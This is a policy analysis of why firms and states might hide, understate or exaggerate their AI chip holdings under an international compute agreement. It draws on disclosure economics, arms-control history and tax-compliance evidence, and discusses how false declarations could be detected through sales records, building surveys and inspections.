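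A Chinese company that declared these chips at home would risk American sanctions and the loss of the middlemen who supplied it, even though selling the chips is legal in China. If Epoch AI's median estimate is about right, the owners of some 660,000 H100e have this reason to leave them off a Chinese register. An amnesty could reduce the legal risk, but declaring the chips would still expose the supplier.

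A firm that illegally resold chips has a motive to overstate its holdings by claiming that it still has them, because import records show that it received them. The same smuggled chip could therefore be falsely listed in one country's register and missing from another's.

Owners can also incriminate themselves with chips they bought legally. Operators built data centres to rent chips to Chinese companies when such rentals appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says its rules have prohibited them since 2023. An operator that truthfully reported its past customers could give proof of a violation it didn't know it was committing.

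### Reasons to claim too many

Firms have reason to overstate their chips to investors and recruits, who tend to be impressed by them. A cloud company's capacity limits how much it can earn, and AI researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. A firm that has exaggerated to either group may repeat the inflated figure in a confidential declaration to keep its statements consistent, even though neither group would see it. If it told investors it had 100,000 chips and actually has 70,000, filing the true figure would create a record that it misled them.

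A quota based on declared holdings would give firms a reason to overstate, even if they have never boasted about their chips. Suppose an agreement requires every firm to cut its chips to 30% below its declared baseline, and a firm called Tern has 10,000. If Tern declares 10,000, it must give up 3,000. If it declares 14,286, it can keep all 10,000. If the agreement instead froze holdings at the declared level, the same lie would let Tern buy 4,286 more chips.

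Tern would have to explain the missing chips to any inspector who counted them, so the lie works best if inspections come late or cover only a sample of sites. A firm could get the same result legally by buying cheap old chips shortly before the counting date. This would help if the quota were based on the number of chips, but much less if it were based on H100e, since an old chip adds little capacity. Setting the counting date in the past would prevent this, but it would require reliable records of what each firm held on that date.

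### Why silence should give a firm away

Firms have several reasons to keep quiet about their chips, but economists have long argued that bad news is hard to hide because an audience assumes a silent firm is concealing something unfavourable. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove any true claim will end up revealing everything, a process called unravelling.

Suppose investors know that firms hold anywhere from 0 to 100,000 chips, with every number equally likely, and value a firm by its holdings. If only firms with more than 90,000 chips declare them, investors will assume that a silent firm has 45,000 on average. Firms with between 45,000 and 90,000 then do better by declaring. Once they do, the average for silent firms falls to 22,500, and firms above that figure declare too. This continues until every firm with chips has declared.

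The argument holds only if investors can verify a firm's claims. In the models Smith describes, a firm may keep quiet, but an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit ensures that whatever it discloses is true.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a firm discloses only if the gain in its valuation exceeds the cost. Smith gives the condition for the firm at the threshold *T*, which is indifferent between declaring and staying silent: *T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]. Here *c* is the cost, and the right-hand side is the average holding of the firms that stay silent.

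Suppose that declaring its chips exposes a firm's trade secrets, and that the firm loses as much value from this as it would gain if investors credited it with 10,000 more chips. Suppose also that holdings are spread evenly from zero, and that firms with fewer than *T* chips stay silent. Investors then assume that a silent firm has the average holding of silent firms, *T*/2. A firm with exactly *T* chips does equally well either way, so *T* − 10,000 = *T*/2 and *T* is 20,000. A firm with 15,000 chips stays silent, because investors value it as if it had 10,000 chips, and declaring would leave it with the value of only 5,000. A firm with 60,000 chips declares, because it keeps the value of 50,000 after the loss. Doubling the loss from declaring would double *T*.

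| Cost of declaring (in chips) | Firms stay silent below | Share of firms silent | Share of all chips undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 40% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 60% | 36% |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

When disclosure costs little, the firms that stay silent hold few of the chips, so making it cheaper would help most where it is expensive. Two recent theory papers complicate this. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can return if firms that cannot afford to verify their claims can spend money on unverified ones instead. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) describes a second possible outcome, with a lower disclosure threshold, in which firms disclose more when costs are higher.

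Dye showed in 1985 that silence can persist even when disclosure costs nothing, if the audience cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose a quarter of firms have no usable records of their chips and cannot prove it, as may be true of operators who only house other people's servers. Firms that know their holdings then disclose only if they have more than about 33,000 chips. Half of the silent firms lack records and average 50,000 chips, while the rest know their holdings and average about 17,000. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent firm as if it had about 33,000 chips, and firms with fewer than that gain by staying silent. Better record-keeping would make this harder, because fewer firms could plausibly claim not to know.

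### A regulator who penalises size

Investors like large holdings, but a regulator enforcing a limit would impose more duties on firms that have them. Unravelling then runs in the opposite order, because the smallest firms are the keenest to declare and the regulator concludes that a silent firm is large. With the same disclosure cost, equivalent to 10,000 chips, a firm declares if its holdings plus 10,000 are below what the regulator assumes about silent firms. Firms with fewer than 80,000 chips therefore declare, and the regulator assumes that a silent firm has 90,000.

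A fifth of firms stay silent, as before, but now they are the largest ones and hold 36% of all chips instead of 4%. If the regulator presumed that every silent firm held the maximum of 100,000 chips, the threshold for staying silent would rise to 90,000 and the undeclared share would fall to 19%. Baker and colleagues propose roughly this when they suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation. But the regulator would then also treat an honest firm with poor records as one of the largest.

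The reversal also changes what a firm has to prove. A firm can convince an investor that it has 60,000 chips by showing them, but to convince a regulator that it has only 15,000, it has to show that there are no others. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes inspections and signal-delay measurements that can check whether chips are where their owner claims, but neither can prove that there are none elsewhere. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling typically fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence a firm has and the firm cannot prove that it has no more. A firm with 90,000 chips can therefore accurately declare 15,000 and omit the rest, avoiding the adverse conclusion that the regulator would draw from silence.

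These models probably overstate how much firms hide, since they assume that managers care only about how the audience values the firm today. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. A firm that expects to deal with the same regulator for decades might likewise accept a heavier burden now so that the regulator believes it later.

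A public declaration would reach investors and regulators at the same time. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) advises firms to stay silent when they are unsure what their audience wants. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news raises a firm's value but makes another party more likely to act against it, and in some outcomes only firms with moderate news disclose. If chip declarations followed this pattern, a mid-sized cloud company might declare willingly, while the smallest firms kept quiet to avoid looking weak and the largest, which would hold most of the undeclared chips, to avoid drawing the regulator's attention.

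## Why would a state hide its chips, especially military and intelligence ones?

A firm that declares its chips worries about competitors, customers and prosecutors. A government also worries that rival governments could use the figures to plan an attack, sabotage or a bigger chip-buying programme of their own. Some governments also want to look stronger or weaker than they are, and some of their computers do work they want to keep secret.

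### Exaggerating strength and concealing it

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some settlement would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and resolve, and have reasons to misrepresent both. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or conceal it if revealing it would leave the state vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

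Fearon uses a small model to show why a rival can't learn a state's strength by asking. State A decides how much of a disputed interest to take, and state B then accepts the loss or fights. A doesn't know how strong B is. Suppose B can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If A took less after some announcements than after others, B would always make the announcement that led A to take the least, whatever its real strength. A knows this, so it takes the same amount whatever B says.

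Suppose nobody checks chip declarations, and rivals would be more cautious toward a state with more chips. A state with 2 million H100e then has a reason to declare 3 million, and its rivals have a reason to disregard the figure. Fearon allows that an announcement can still be informative if making it has consequences that a weaker state would not accept, or if the two sides deal with each other often enough for a reputation to matter. Letting inspectors into the data halls meets the first condition, because a state that had exaggerated would have to show them empty racks.

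Concealment also has drawbacks. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who thought Russian contempt for the Japanese army might have come from that army's deliberate secrecy. If so, the secrecy that helped Japan on the battlefield may also have made Russia less willing to compromise beforehand. A state with more chips than its rivals suspect would likewise have to choose between hiding them to keep the advantage of surprise and revealing them to make its rivals more willing to compromise.

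It is harder for a state to exaggerate its chip holdings than its resolve. A state that declared 500,000 imaginary H100s would have to point to buildings supplied with more than 600 megawatts. It could claim that the extra chips were in secret military sites. A rival could not disprove this, but by Fearon's argument it would have no reason to believe it. A state, like a firm, would still benefit from exaggerating if an agreement cut every state's holdings by a percentage of the declared baseline.

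*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, obstructed inspectors because he was afraid of what else they would find out. The paper rejects the common account that he kept the world guessing about his weapons to deter Iran, which is the usual example of a weak state bluffing. It relies on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that account and ample evidence against it.

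### When monitoring exposes too much

A state can always prove that it is complying with an arms limit by giving its rival enough access, so fear of cheating can't fully explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse this access because monitoring reveals more than whether they are complying. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

The model has two states, a monitor and a state that might arm. In each period the monitor either takes a costly action, such as an invasion or its own arms build-up, or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to start arming in secret. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Everyone can see when it succeeds, but if it fails, the monitor detects the attempt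 with probability τ, which is higher when the state is open to monitoring.

Without a deal the state will arm, since an armed state gets better offers, and the monitor may respond with an arms race or a war. A deal saves both sides these costs. The saving, *S*, is also the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for restraint, and it withdraws the reward if it catches the other side cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state will keep its word if

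[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*,

where *G* is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded in arming than if the monitor caught and punished it. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

For illustration, suppose *S* is 20, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.1. If *G* is 100, the monitor needs at least a 39% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If *G* is 200, it needs at least 94%. Spies and satellites may provide that much on their own, in which case the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise, the state has to let inspectors in.

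Letting inspectors in adds another condition for a deal, because the monitor may learn things that would help it in a war. Coe and Vaynman consider two gains, the monitor's from exploiting its access and the other state's from expelling the inspectors and arming. If together these exceed the total value of keeping the peace, no division of that value will satisfy both states. Access is therefore safe only up to a limit. Suppose that the limit in the example is the access that gives a 60% chance of detection. The states can then make a deal when *G* is 100 but not when *G* is 200, even though a deal would leave both better off.

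The model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could allow more monitoring until cheating was pointless. In the model, the only obstacle to a deal is therefore the other information that monitoring reveals.

Coe and Vaynman's model needs some care when applied to AI. It assumes that a state can make only modest progress in one period, so the monitor has time to react. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ ban threshold in less than three hours, faster than any inspector could respond. Buying the chips and building the data center takes much longer, which is a good reason to check the chips rather than wait for evidence of a banned training run. The model also treats arming only as an expense, while AI chips earn money. Coe and Vaynman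 acknowledge that they don't account for limits that would also sacrifice valuable civilian activity.

A state might also want no deal at all, however well the deal protected its secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley argues that a state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no incentive to join, although the trailing state might welcome the warning.

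### Three attempts at inspection

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with cases in which officials discussed the trade-off. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was backing efforts to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

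A refusal to declare chips is a reliable sign of a violation only if the refuser has no other secrets to protect. An intelligence agency that turned inspectors away from a data hall might be hiding an illegal training run or the names of the people it spies on. This is a problem for the proposal by Baker and colleagues that states could treat a refusal to declare as a sign of a violation.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production, and checking them would have required inspections. Britain opposed those inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would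 stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack if inspectors revealed the shortages. Refusing inspections let Britain hide its weakness without making the false claims that a bluff requires.

A large data centre is huge and slow to build, like a battleship, but it can easily switch from civilian to military work, like an aircraft factory. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both uses to some degree. As Daley summarises their comparison, missile silos are distinct and visible, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. He places AI computing between the two, because a rival can find the building but the same cluster may serve a chatbot, an intelligence analyst and a weapons laboratory.

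States can sometimes redesign inspections until the trade-off between verification and secrecy becomes tolerable, as they did when negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

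Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds. This fits Vaynman's argument in a 2026 book that domestic changes, such as a new leader, can lead adversaries who expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### Total, location and purpose

How much a state loses by disclosing a list of its data centres depends on what the list reveals. Coe and Vaynman ask which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being counted. A commercial data centre in a country with a free press holds few other secrets, but almost everything in one run by an intelligence agency may be secret.

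A chip declaration can reveal a state's total capacity, the location of its chips and, usually by inference, their purpose. The total is the easiest to disclose, because chips work just as well after a rival has counted them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast weapons such as tanks, which stay useful when the enemy knows about them, with clandestine capabilities, which may not. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability it had lost.

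Green and Long suggest that officials ask how unique a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet command systems, known as CANOPY WING. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses easily, so the United States had an obvious reason to keep it secret. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that the Soviets were lying about how they had shot down a Korean airliner. Other sources could supply similar intercepts, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2019), Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to signal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.

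By those tests, a state with a large stock of ordinary AI chips has little reason to hide the total. It can buy more of the same chips, and a rival that learns the number can't switch them off. The leading state might even want to advertise its total to discourage rivals from racing. Its main reasons to hide the total would be fear that rivals would respond by building faster, or an agreement that imposed bigger cuts on bigger holders.

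A state may also hide its chips to conceal what it uses them for. If it uses 5,000 chips to search for flaws in a rival's computer networks, the rival could repair those flaws once it knew where to look. The register in the MIRI draft does not record purpose, but a reader can infer much about it from a site's location, such as a hall beside a signals-intelligence headquarters. Daley adds that a monitor studying chip inventories, network traffic and workloads could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

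If a register asked what chips were used for, some states would probably lie. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. A government could similarly declare the right number of chips at the right address but call the site a weather centre. Inspectors who only count chips wouldn't have to decide whether that was true, which is an argument for not asking about purpose.

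### Data centres under attack

A state may fear that a list of its chip locations could become a list of targets, and data centres have already been attacked. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused further water damage.

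More than six months later, the Abu Dhabi and Bahrain sites were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Over 130 services remained disrupted at one and 140 at the other, and Amazon had restored five at each. These were general cloud facilities. AI data centres tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion by the newspaper's estimate.

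Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) could not establish whether Iran had targeted Amazon deliberately. The threat became clearer that spring, when Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia, accusing them of contributing to the attacks on Iran. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Guard said in July it had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. This is Iran's own account of what it hit.

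But the attacks are weak evidence that declaring a site's location endangers it. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centres it has, only that they are grouped in 39 regions, and the drones hit them anyway. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are massive and hard to hide. A capable enemy would learn little from seeing the address of a 100,000-chip site on a confidential register.

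An attacker could learn more from the register's other columns. Amazon designs its services so that losing one data centre matters little, but Chapple said that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for the work. A list of chip counts and connections would help an attacker work out which buildings to hit together. An address would also be more useful for a small or buried site, which is harder to find from above. Emirati officials have raised the idea of building data centres underground.

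To protect a data center from missiles, a state could disclose only its approximate location. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their position by answering signals from servers around the world, and note that this might reveal only a general location. The method requires new chips or added processors, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. Inspectors would also have no address to visit, so they could not count the chips there.

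States could also exchange locations and promise not to attack them. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988 covering their nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists every January since 1992, including in years when their armies were fighting. A promise won't stop a state that has decided on war, and each country had presumably already identified most of the other's large nuclear sites. Still, two long-hostile governments judged that the lists did them more good than harm.

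### How a total can expose a secret programme

Declaring a total reveals little about a country with millions of chips in commercial hands, but it can reveal much more about the few that its armed forces and intelligence agencies hold, because a rival that knows the commercial count can subtract it from the total.

Suppose a state declares a total of 5 million H100e, and its companies' entries add up to 4.9 million. The government must have the other 100,000. At the next quarterly update, the difference is 140,000. A rival now knows that the government has added 40,000 H100e in three months. At half utilisation, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations over the next three months. The rival can estimate how large a model the government might train and start looking near known government sites for a new electrical load of about 50 megawatts.

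If a state left its classified chips out of the total, a rival might still detect them. Chipmakers and exporters keep sales records, and a rival that could estimate how many chips had entered the country would find 140,000 missing, which might look like a treaty violation. Governments therefore have a reason to keep classified purchases out of ordinary sales records too, which would make even honest companies' records less useful for checking declarations.

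American intelligence budgets offer a partial test of how dangerous it is to disclose a total. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, published the overall figures for 1997 and 1998, about $26.6 billion and $26.7 billion, but refused to continue because he said a series would show adversaries the trend. Congress later required disclosure, and the government has published a total for every year since 2007. That has evidently been tolerable, but a chip total could reveal more, because one new cluster could double an agency's chips, while one new programme hardly changes a budget spread over many activities.

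A state's chip declarations can reveal more over time, because a rival can store every quarter's figures and analyse them later with better tools. Daley expects a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences provides less data, leaving its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which renew the state's fear. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

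### The submarine clause

Nuclear negotiators faced the problem of military exemptions half a century ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published INFCIRC/153 in 1972 as the model for its inspection agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Those states may still use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, which in practice means submarine reactors, and they don't want inspectors aboard the submarines. Paragraph 14 lets them withdraw that material from inspection.

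The state must first tell the agency what it is doing and make clear that the use doesn't break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material won't go into weapons while it is exempt. The two sides then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. The agency's consent covers matters such as timing and reporting, but the agency can't veto the military activity and doesn't receive classified information about it.

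This precedent is useful for chips because its exemption covers inspection but not accounting. Under a similar clause, a defence ministry would report that it held, say, 30,000 H100s and 10,000 TPUs outside monitoring, without giving their locations or purposes, and would report again when any of them returned to civilian use.

The same clause also shows the risk of exempting military material. Once the material leaves inspection, the agency depends largely on the state's word about what happens to it, and some submarines run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. No state used paragraph 14 in its first fifty years, so nobody knows how well it would work with a dishonest state. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s, and Brazil and Australia have since opened talks with the agency.

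An exemption from monitoring for military use would be easier to abuse with chips than with reactor uranium. Uranium in a reactor core must be removed and processed before it can be used in a weapon, which takes time and special facilities. A chip that analyses satellite photographs one day can train a banned model the next without being moved, and can even do so for a civilian company working over a network. If Tern Compute leased its site of 6,000 H100s to the defence ministry, the site could leave the monitored stock on the day the lease was signed and reach 10²⁴ operations about two days later.

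### Four ways to treat military chips

| Treatment | What rivals learn | Easiest way to cheat | Cost to the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Relabel civilian chips as military | None |
| Secret total within a national ceiling | One number, and how it changes | Understate the number, or run banned work on exempt chips | Some risk of exposing new programmes |
| Declared sites with managed access | Addresses and chip counts | Run banned work between visits | Known locations, visits by foreigners |
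| No AI chips at military sites | That the bases should hold none | Keep an undeclared cluster on a base | Dependence on commercial data centres |

A full exemption would be the easiest to negotiate but would encourage the most relabelling, since any firm with a government contract could claim it. Coe and Vaynman do defend one incomplete arrangement, the nuclear deal between Iran and the United States. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that perfect transparency might have been too unsafe for Iran to accept.

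That defence works because a bomb needs fissile material, and the monitored plants were where Iran would make it. The nearest equivalent for chips is the small number of factories that make them. If inspectors could count every new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a buyer, they would notice an exempt military stock growing, but they still would not know what the chips were being used for.

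If military chips count towards the national ceiling through a secret total, a government gains no extra chips by relabelling civilian ones as military. Relabelling would still free those chips from monitoring, so the agreement would also need to cap the exempt share. The safe size of that cap depends on what the agreement forbids. At half utilisation, 50,000 exempt H100s would take about 230 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, which might be acceptable if that were the limit and inspectors were watching the rest of the stock. They would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in under six hours. Even 32 chips would reach it in a year, so a limit that strict leaves room for only a token exemption.

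The number of military chips would also be hard to check, though a government could at least record it in a sealed declaration that it could not secretly change later. A state that wanted to exaggerate its holdings would like this treatment as much as one that wanted to hide them, since only the cap would limit how many military chips it could claim.

Prohibiting AI chips at military sites would be a much clearer rule, because inspectors who found a covered cluster on a base would not have to argue about its purpose. Armed forces already buy computing from civilian companies. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, which extend to classified work. Small sets of chips in ships and aircraft could stay below a threshold such as 16 H100e. But someone would still have to confirm that bases had no covered clusters, and inspecting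 a base exposes its other secrets whether or not it has chips.

The ban would also move classified work into commercial buildings that inspectors would routinely visit. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would colocate secrets with chips at sites that had few secrets before. It would also give an enemy a stronger reason to attack those buildings, since a civilian site that contributes effectively to military action can become a lawful target under the laws of war. The Revolutionary Guard gave much the same reason for threatening American technology companies.

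Managed access would put military sites on the register but let the host cover or withhold sensitive items as long as it answered the inspectors' question some other way. This works better when the question is narrow. The missile treaty's sensor succeeded because it only had to establish whether a missile was of the banned type. How many chips are in a hall is nearly as narrow a question, and a host could answer it with the screens switched off and the cables covered. What the chips are computing is a much broader question, and the answer may be the information the host needs to keep secret.

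Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from all other information and let the inspected state verify what the systems collected, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

Managed access can probably support an honest count of military chips before it can show what the chips are used for. If an agreement limits only holdings, a count would be enough. A government might accept one at its larger and better-known sites while keeping a small, capped allowance of uncounted chips for sites whose existence is secret. Under a ban on training runs as strict as MIRI's, even a small allowance would be too large, and the state would have to open the sites it most wants to hide.

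## How likely is a false declaration to be caught?

Chips left off a declaration could be discovered through the manufacturer's sales records, satellite images of the building that houses them, or the technicians who work there. The risk of discovery depends mainly on the size of the undeclared site and on whether the declarer controls the people who could expose it.

### Matching sellers' records with owners' declarations

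*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power, and are not counts of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100e.

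Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a single group, own 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the owners of the remaining 3.36 million include smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, government-backed projects and businesses that buy their own machines. Many of them are probably missing from the list only because nobody has published their purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million H100e without a known owner. Smugglers may have taken some of those to China.

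The largest owners' declarations would be the easiest to check, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all publish audited accounts. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI already compares sellers' accounts with buyers'. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership figures, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, even though that spending was growing fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

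A treaty body with invoices and serial numbers could make the comparison much more exact. Suppose Nvidia reports that 10,000 H100s went to Tern Compute, and Tern declares only 8,500. Tern would have to account for the 1,500 serial numbers missing from its declaration by producing the chips, naming a buyer or proving that it destroyed them. If it named a buyer, the body could look for the same numbers in the buyer's declaration, so a false claim would hold up only if the buyer lied too.

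Some gaps between sales records and declared holdings would be innocent. According to Epoch AI, chip makers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that builds servers. The treaty body would also need reports from server makers and distributors, or chips would seem to be missing when they were only somewhere between the factory and the data center.

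Comparing totals is a far weaker check than comparing serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that a mistake over Oracle's chips inflated both the unattributed stock and the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. An error of that size could hide 100 missing sites of 10,000 H100e each.

But a rival checking a state's declaration may have only totals to compare it with. Epoch AI uses customs and domestic production data to estimate which countries the chips are in. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100e, including capacity rented through the cloud, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. China could declare 2 million or 4 million without contradicting that estimate.

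China also makes some of its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated performance. Huawei's sales records would be a useful check on a Chinese cloud company's declaration, but a much weaker check on the Chinese government's, because the government could tell Huawei what to report.

### How outside records change what taxpayers declare

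Tax offices have long checked people's declarations against records kept by others. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment with the Danish tax authority in which auditors thoroughly checked a randomly chosen half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Taxpayers had left out about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but roughly 40% of the income that nobody else had reported.

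The researchers then sent randomly selected taxpayers letters warning that an audit was likely. Recipients declared more of the income that only they knew about. The letters had no effect on declarations of income that third parties had reported, because people already declared almost all of it.

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, found a similar pattern in its estimates for 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers misreported about 1% of income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. The figure was 6% for income that third parties report but don't withhold tax from, 15% for income with partial reporting and 55% for income with little or no reporting.

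These results suggest that matching records would prevent more false chip declarations than extra inspections of the same owners, and that inspectors should concentrate on chips with poor records. The comparison with taxes works best for firms that buy from an independent manufacturer. Employers have a reason to report wages in full because they can deduct them from taxable profit, and a chip maker has a reason to report all its sales because they count as revenue. If a state buys from a chip maker it controls, the maker's records are not independent, so the state's declaration is harder to check, like the income of a shopkeeper paid in cash.

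The tax figures probably understate evasion, since auditors can miss income that left no trace, including payments that employers and workers both concealed. Governments also have stronger motives to cheat than most taxpayers, and a defence ministry might accept a risk of being caught that would deter most people. Tax offices receive third-party reports on nearly every wage-earner, but nobody has complete records of the AI chips already delivered. The monthly reports that American exporters now file cover only certain new shipments.

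### Finding the buildings

An owner who kept chips out of the sales records would still have to put them in a building. Epoch AI's database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to its *Methodology*. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, across 86 sites, and by late November Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's report that Epoch AI had located sites housing only 15% of the world's AI chips is out of date.

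The half missing from Epoch AI's data doesn't show how likely a false declaration is to go undetected. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly covers the United States and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that it may have missed many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity. Permits are among its best sources, but how much local governments publish varies from country to country, so a site in Ohio may be much easier to document than an identical one in another country.

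Once researchers have found a building, they can estimate what is inside from its cooling equipment, permits and power supply. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six sources that put each building's power capacity between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. It expects 80% of its estimates of a site's computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. That is accurate enough to expose an owner who declares only a third of the chips in a building, but inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips to find a shortfall of a tenth.

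Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100e (roughly 10 megawatts) are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on an ordinary building. At 1,000 H100e the equipment is much less distinctive, and at 100 there is little to see from above.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, likely an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors visiting five sites a day could visit 1,325 in nine months, but would need more than 16 years to visit 30,000.

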